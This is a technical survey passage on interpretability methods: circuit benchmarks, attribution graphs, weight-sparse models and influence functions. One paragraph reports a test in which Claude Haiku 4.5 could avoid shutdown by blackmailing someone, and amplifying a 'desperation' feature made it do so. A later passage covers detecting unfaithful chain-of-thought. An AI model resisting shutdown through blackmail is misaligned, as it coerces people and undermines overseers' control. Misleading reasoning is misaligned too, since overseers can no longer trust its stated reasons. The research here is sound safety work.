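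A circuit that scores well reproduces the model's preference, but it may still be incorrect. No established method gives a provably correct circuit for a real language model, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). Researchers can, however, write a small program and train a network to carry it out in known places, so that they know the true connections. On one such network, Mueller and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the rest, where 0.5 is chance. Attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.81 in its best version, and exact patching scored 0.28.

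*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later entry to the benchmark, in which a team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The team's circuits scored 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 small. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B they scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching, so success on the best-known task does not guarantee success on others.

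Circuits may not transfer even between versions of one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching on sentences about two people to find a circuit with 5% of GPT-2's connections. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. A circuit found on a variant of the task about letters scored much higher on the two-person sentences, at 0.42.

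Vaidyanathan and colleagues object to benchmarks that average faithfulness evenly over circuit size. This gives circuits with 50–51% of the components as much weight as circuits with 1–2%, although only the small ones narrow down where a behaviour comes from. In their example from Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking of heads recovers the behaviour with very small circuits and another needs larger ones. The second ranking scores slightly higher on the benchmark's measure, but the first scores higher on a measure that emphasises small circuits, by 0.76 to 0.59.

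Researchers also test a circuit by removing it and leaving the rest of the model alone. Removing a circuit for a task involving names should disrupt that task without damaging addition. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing circuits found with integrated gradients was among the most disruptive interventions for four of five tasks. But for three tasks, these circuits scored below zero after the researchers subtracted the damage to the other tasks, because the same attention heads kept appearing in circuits for different tasks. The model probably uses these heads for many purposes.

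Their own search method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together and learns which sets have large effects, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. With one setting per model, it averaged 0.65 for disruption, while exact patching of single heads averaged 0.64. After subtracting the damage to other tasks, the averages were 0.48 and 0.47. Considering interactions between heads therefore brought little improvement on average, though it changed the results for the name movers. The method's clearer advantage is speed on large models: on its slowest task for Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14–16 minutes, while exact patching took 97.

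An investigator may also want to test what an intermediate step represents. *MIB* tests the hypothesis that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a one. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If researchers copy the supposed "carry" features from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. With the best method and layer, Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answers 65% of the time. Either the model does something more complicated than carrying a one, or the method did not isolate the right features.

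### One behaviour, many circuits

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the chosen criteria. They tested whether explanations were identifiable in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

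Researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. These readings can describe different algorithms. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which use different intermediate steps.

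Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to groups of units. Each match passed the same kind of test as the carry example, with perfect accuracy.

The problem grew with network size. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

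Two circuits count as different even if they share all but one connection, so 85 circuits can overlap heavily. The networks are also tiny, and nobody can repeat the full count on a language model. Still, the researchers chose networks in which they could check every possibility, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to explain why it would.

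A circuit that leaves out an input can be adequate for predicting a network's output but not for changing it. In the network with two interchangeable inputs, a circuit with only a or only b correctly predicts the normal output. But a developer who believed the circuit with only a, and disabled a to stop the behaviour, would fail because b would still produce it.

More varied interventions can rule out candidates, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows with a similar pair of redundant pathways. Suppose a and b are both 0 and the investigator sets a to 1. The network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only b predicts 0. Setting b to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only a, which leaves only the circuit with both inputs. Choosing the simplest circuit would not have worked, because the two wrong ones are equally simple. In a large network, investigators don't know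 in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, so the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence.

### Explanations of random networks

The same paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many regions and did not correct for chance matches.

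Interpretability methods can produce similar errors. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found plausible features, circuits and matches to algorithms in untrained networks with random weights. A convincing explanation of a trained network is therefore weak evidence if the method would also produce one for an untrained network.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network as well. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

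p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 randomised copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies can reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21. Randomising every weight tests whether training had any effect, while randomising one block of layers tests whether that block contributed.

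The paper tries this on linear probes. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. Where a layer did not, the probe's success is no evidence that the layer computed anything useful. The layer may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the representations of individual words and survives random processing.

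These experiments cover only probes, though the formula also applies to circuits. The test also doesn't address redundancy. If a trained network has two interchangeable pathways, a circuit containing only one of them could beat every random copy and still be incomplete. The paper therefore recommends reporting how much results vary with the data, random seed and type of intervention, and which rival explanations remain. Software is starting to make this easier. *CircuitKIT* (2026), for example, combines thirteen search algorithms with six diagnostic tests and matched baselines.

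### Using connections to predict a feature's effect

Testing every feature takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones are likely to matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reported that a feature's downstream connections help to predict this. The researchers studied transcoder features and ranked their connections by a measure that depends partly on how often the two features are active together, so connections that exist in the weights but rarely operate rank lower.

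Two of the features responded to the word "green" in similar contexts and directly promoted similar words. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing feature A had no effect. Their connections may explain this difference, since feature A led to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming, and feature B led to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". When the researchers then asked for the code for green, suppressing feature A changed the answer to the code for blue.

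To see whether this works more generally, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
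|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the texts alone, the usual basis for describing a feature, was hardly better than guessing. Connections helped more than the promoted words did, but even with all the information, the right feature would rank about second in a group of four. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

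The researchers also tried the approach on features related to desperation, in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features about discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail someone, but strengthening the others did not. The connections could therefore help investigators decide which features to test first. However, the connections summarise behaviour over many texts, so one that is usually strong may play no part in a particular answer.

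## Tracing one output through a language model

An attribution graph is a diagram meant to show which connections produced a model's answer to a single prompt. It contains the features active on that prompt, with arrows (edges) for their estimated effects on each other and on the next token. Most recent work builds on the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described in *Circuit Tracing*. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

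### Replacing the MLP layers

Effects are hard to trace through an MLP layer. A sparse autoencoder's feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that circuits built from such features can therefore become intractably large. They instead used transcoders, which take an MLP layer's input and learn to predict its output using a few active features. An investigator can then trace effects from feature to feature without going through the neurons.

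Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_n = D_1→n a_1 + D_2→n a_2 + … + D_n→n a_n.

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_n is the estimated output of MLP layer n. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to bring the estimates close to the real outputs while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

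Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often repeat the same information across layers, which keeps it strong. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced it to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out part of the mechanism if the repetition matters in the original model.

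Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or very confident. Still, a replacement whose prediction differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original.

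### Correcting the replacement for one prompt

The researchers therefore adjust the replacement to fit each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from every other position. They then hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. They also add an error term to each layer, equal to the difference between the layer's real output and the transcoder's estimate.

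The error terms guarantee that the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

With the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the input of later features. The edge from a source s to a target t is

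A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. To find w, the computer adds up every route from the directions that s writes to, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, to the direction that t reads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before JumpReLU applies the threshold.

Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has these incoming edges:

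| Source | Activation | Connection | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Another feature | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.8 |

The receiving feature's total input is 3.5, so it is active if its threshold is 2. Setting the "Texas" feature to zero would lower the total to 1.5 and switch the receiving feature off. Researchers can test this prediction in the original model. They can also trace the "Texas" feature back to its own sources, but an error term has no incoming edges, so they can't trace that part of the explanation any further.

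### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers estimate each node's influence on the output along all routes. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" supplies 2.0 out of 4.5, or 44%, of the input to the "Austin" feature. If a "Dallas" feature supplies half the input to "Texas", its influence on "Austin" through "Texas" is 22%.

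By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the inputs to its most important nodes, the default graph with 55 nodes accounted for 70%, and a graph with 27 nodes accounted for 58%.

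People then label the remaining features, using the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their connections. They also group features that play the same role on this prompt. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one.

### From Dallas to Austin

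*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" promoted features for naming a capital. These two paths met at features for saying "Austin". A direct connection also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

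To check the graph, the researchers changed groups of features in the original model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the "capital" features, the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features weakened, and the "Texas" features stayed about the same. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

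They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found the corresponding "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model can use the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came from this route and how much from the shortcut.

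The tests also confirm less than they may seem to. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer and let only the later layers respond. Within the altered layers, the direct effects have to agree with the graph, so finding them there doesn't confirm the graph. The informative results come from the later layers, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

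Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little. They kept the attention patterns fixed during their tests, whereas in ordinary use changing one feature can alter where the model attends. The tests are therefore better evidence for the direction of the main effects than for their size.

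Even a striking result can be a coincidence. When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also altered the original model and the corrected replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew over later layers, so a graph is more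 reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They built the tools, chose the prompts, and judged the results themselves, with no fixed standard for what counted as satisfying. A different set of prompts could give a very different figure.

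When the method works, an experienced user can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, although checking it takes longer. Most of the computation goes into training the transcoder beforehand. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, and 3,844 hours for the version with 9 billion.

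Other researchers can now build their own graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for open models, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since re-implemented it.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word, which is one of the most important questions. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" back to the letter B beside 1945, but didn't show how the model picked the right option.

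The error terms can also hide the important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the refusal to anything in the request. Ordinary prompts have this problem too. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt.

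An output sometimes depends on a feature being inactive, but the graph shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that features for familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an investigator needs to know that these "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, an investigator would have to guess which of millions of inactive features to add to the graph.

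Pruning and grouping simplify the graph further. The published diagrams often leave out features that only represent facts such as the prompt being about arithmetic, although the model needs those features to produce a number. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams explain, so a reader can't tell from a diagram how much is missing.

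Labels are another source of error. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, but the researchers first labeled it as responding to any sum ending in 5. They could correct such mistakes by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a wrong label on a refusal feature would be much harder to notice. Features can be narrower than their labels suggest. Haiku completed twelve different prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

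Finally, each graph explains only one token. In a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph for that word led back to features for "rabbit" that were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. This is good evidence of planning. However, showing how the plan affected the words in between took further analysis, and fully explaining a page of text would take hundreds of graphs.

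### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) deal with the missing attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of positions. The score multiplies information from the position that is looking, the query, by information from the position it might look at, the key. If features describe both positions, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

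score = sum of f_i × g_j × M_ij + bias and error terms.

Here f_i is the strength of feature i at the query, g_j is the strength of feature j at the key, and M_ij is how strongly the head matches the two. The largest terms show which feature pairs drew the head's attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so they know which scores to examine.

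In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried "Sally" to the answer attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the first "Sally", but only where certain heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated when only a few were altered.

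Kamath and colleagues also used the method to trace how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign of the process one might expect, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the question.

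For the question about the war, the heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features, and experiments that moved these features between options supported this explanation. But error terms in the graph still hid most of the central step, which was how the model identified 1945 as correct. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored other positions, even though positions compete for attention. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. This makes effects through MLP layers nonlinear, so the graph's edges through those layers are less likely to hold for other prompts.

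### Tracing neurons and automating the labels

A graph built from neurons has no error terms because it doesn't use a transcoder. Arora and colleagues built this kind of graph and found 257 neurons behind Llama's answer about Dallas. They still held the attention patterns fixed and replaced the other nonlinear steps with linear ones that matched the model's values on the prompt. But they used this version of the model only to calculate the edges, and tested the results in the original model.

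Arora and colleagues also criticise the case for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons, but their comparison switched off all weakly active neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that a fair test would apply the same tracing method to the neurons without first switching any off. In 50 questions about state capitals, they found one neuron that could change the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Results from 50 prompts are better evidence of a general mechanism than a single graph, though all 50 questions had the same form.

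A graph with hundreds of neurons is slow to label by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. It calculates how much each word in the prompt contributed to each neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model writes several candidate labels for each group. A second model predicts the contributions from each label alone, and the system keeps the label that leads to the most accurate predictions.

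They compared these labels with human ones on eight groups of neurons from the questions about capitals. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual contributions.

| What the label describes | Human labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Words that activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Tokens that the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The automatic labels scored about as well as the human ones for inputs and better for outputs. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the system picked each label by this same score. An automatic label could still be much worse in individual cases, such as the words that activate the "say Austin" group, where it scored 0.44 and the human label scored 0.67. A person still has to choose the number of groups, and good labels don't correct wrong edges in the graph.

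Calculating contributions over the whole prompt can also show when distant text activated a neuron. The usual displays show only a few words around the point where a neuron is active, but *ADAG* found that the preceding eight tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

Other work tries to trace more than one token. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this text reflects the calculation behind the answer. To reduce the computation needed for tracing, the method selects a few tokens from each sentence, preferring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It then builds a small graph for each sentence and compares the sequence of graphs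 with the written reasoning. This detected misleading reasoning better than earlier methods on four datasets, but it produces only a score, so an investigator would still have to find out how the model reached its answer.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. If the same groups turn up in many graphs, investigators won't have to start from scratch with each prompt.

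### Measuring the graphs of an image generator

Attribution graphs also work outside language models. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds them for FLUX.1, which turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains the activation of one feature at one layer, position and step.

Before pruning, the contributions in a graph add up exactly to the target feature's input, apart from a constant that the researchers set aside. The sum would be exact however poor the transcoders were, because the error terms make up the difference. For example, if features supply 3 units of an input of 5 and error terms supply the other 2, the sum is exact even though 40% of the input is unexplained.

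Pruning removes more than half of the nodes and about nine tenths of the edges, but increases the average relative error in this sum by only about 4 percentage points. This error doesn't measure faithfulness, only whether the contributions still add up.

The intervention experiments are better evidence of faithfulness. In ten of them, annotators compared images generated with and without a change to the model, not knowing which was which. One experiment addressed the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active together. The graph therefore helped the researchers choose what to change, though it did not predict the result exactly.

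These results cover a small part of the process. The transcoders replace MLP layers in 16 of the model's 57 blocks, and a single graph can take 40 minutes on an H100. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and pursued those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They chose these before knowing whether an intervention would work, which makes the successes more convincing but doesn't show how often a randomly chosen graph would be useful.

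### Training models with fewer connections

Developers could also train models to be easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections to trace, and the model has less room to spread one concept over many neurons.

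They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they set every other part of the model to its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

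The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model produces the matching mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this account includes the attention step, has no error terms and applies to every prompt in the task.

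Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure. The model determines how many brackets will close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list dilutes this average, so the model should start to treat nested lists as simple ones. The researchers confirmed this in the complete model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting behaviour on new inputs is a much harder test of an explanation than reproducing known answers.

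*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models it tested.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers also had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and concepts were still spread over several nodes in the more complex tasks.

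One way around this inefficiency is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, so it is unclear whether bridges would help with larger models.

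### Training a model to use labelled concepts

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model that fills in masked words, is far larger, with 8 billion weights. Madsen and colleagues made only its last stage easy to trace. An ordinary network first processes the text, and then a layer called the concept module adds up labelled concepts and a remainder that the labels don't cover. The developers compiled more than 33,000 concepts and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them.

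On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the other models also differ in their data and training. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The models performed slightly worse with the module, and the gap did not grow with scale. This is good evidence that adding the module sacrifices little performance, at least up to the sizes they tested.

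The penalty is small because the module makes little of the model traceable. It contains about 4% of the weights and shows which concepts led to a word. To trace how the model got from the prompt to those concepts, an investigator would have to examine the ordinary network before the module and again deal with attention, superposition and missing features.

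## Tracing behaviour back to training data

Attribution graphs and circuits describe a trained network. They may show that a finger detector contributed to the answer "fish", but not whether the network learned that connection from photographs of anglers. To investigate this kind of question, researchers use training data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if developers removed or reweighted particular training examples.

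The comparison is between the actual model and the one the same training procedure would have produced without those examples. A training photograph can therefore look almost identical to the one the network is classifying and still have had no effect, if the network learned the same thing from a thousand similar ones. The behaviour can be anything that researchers can calculate from the model and differentiate, including the activation of the finger detector. Most studies use the loss on a query, the text or image whose prediction researchers want to explain.

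The direct method is to leave out one example, retrain, and repeat for the next. A dataset of a million examples would need a million training runs, and testing groups of examples would take far more. Most methods therefore estimate each example's effect from the existing model.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a training example. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

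Give every training example an importance c, which is normally 1. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) × [c1·L(z1, θ) + c2·L(z2, θ) + … + cn·L(zn, θ)],

where L(z1, θ) is the loss on the first example, and so on. At the minimum, the gradients of these terms cancel out. Setting one example's importance to 0 takes away its gradient, ∇L(z), so the average gradient becomes −∇L(z)/n and the weights have to move until it is zero again.

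How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that records how quickly the slope for each weight changes as each weight moves. A small move Δθ changes the average gradient by about HΔθ. To restore the balance, HΔθ must equal ∇L(z)/n, which gives

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, is like dividing by the curvature, since the same push moves the weights further along a shallow valley than up a steep slope. Multiplying the result by the query's own gradient turns the change in the weights into a change in the loss on the query z′:

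change in loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example helped the model with this query.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². Fitting it to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 gives their mean, 4. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change θ by −6/5, or −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5.

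| Number removed | Real change in the estimate | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

The predictions are a fifth too small because the formula uses the curvature from all five examples, although only four remain after the removal. With a million examples, the error would be one part in a million. The error is larger when several examples are removed together. If the 4 and the 10 are both removed, the formula adds their separate effects and predicts a change of −1.2, but the mean falls to 2, a change of −2.

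Estimating the change in loss from the change in weights adds another error. For example, if the query is the number 2, the model's loss on it is 2. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the loss by 2.4, which is impossible because the loss can't be negative. It actually falls by 1.875.

### Assumptions that large networks break

The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards from there in every direction. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that both assumptions are usually false for neural networks. Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions.

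Network B from the earlier example shows why flat directions are a problem. In one of its two possible histories, x2 was 0 in every training example, so the weight v never affected the loss. The curvature of the loss with respect to v was therefore 0, and the formula would have to divide by 0. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small positive number to the curvature. For network B, this gives the correct result, that no training example influenced v. In general, though, it changes what the formula estimates, and the result may no longer match what would happen if developers left out the example and retrained.

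Even retraining a model without a training example doesn't give a single answer for that example's effect, because a new random seed changes the model too. If removing the example changes a probability by 0.001 and changing the seed changes it by 0.01, researchers can learn almost nothing about the example's effect from one retrained model.

The Hessian is also far too big to compute. For a model with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, it has 10¹⁶ entries.

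### Approximating the curvature or following the whole run

The crudest shortcut ignores curvature and scores a training example by how closely its gradient matches the query's. Sindlinger and colleagues call their version GradSim. TrackStar instead estimates curvature from how gradients vary together across many examples. K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature matrix by combining two much smaller matrices.

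A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing one for every document is impractical. TRAK, a method from 2023, compresses each gradient with a random projection that roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It then corrects for curvature in the smaller space. Later methods compress further. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), LoRIF stores 64 numbers per layer instead of the 1,024 an ordinary projection stores, and researchers have used it on models with 70 billion weights.

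These methods still analyse only the end of training. *MAGIC* (2025) instead differentiates through the whole run, treating the final output as a function of every example's importance. This produces a metagradient, which lists how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each example's importance. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

In the example with five numbers, suppose the estimate starts at 0 and training stops after one step with a learning rate of 0.5. The average gradient is −4, so the estimate ends at 2. The data point 10 contributed 0.5 × 10/5 = 1 to this step, and the metagradient correctly predicts that setting its importance to 0 lowers the estimate by 1. The influence formula predicts a fall of (10 − 2)/5 = 1.6 because it assumes training has finished.

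With more training steps, a metagradient also becomes an approximation, because removing an example early changes the gradients of the others later. After two steps, it predicts a fall of 1.3, but the actual fall is 1.4. On real networks, *MAGIC* reports near-exact predictions by standard measures.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data. But each query needs its own metagradient, and Sindlinger and colleagues left *MAGIC* out of their comparison because it scales poorly to many queries. Researchers can also take gradients through training with respect to other choices, such as the learning rate.

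### Scoring estimates against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers pick random subsets of the training data, add up the attribution scores in each subset to predict the effect of removing it, and retrain without it to measure the actual effect. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects. In the table above, the correlation is perfect even though every non-zero prediction is a fifth too small. A high score therefore shows that a method gets the relative effects right, but not that it gets their size right.

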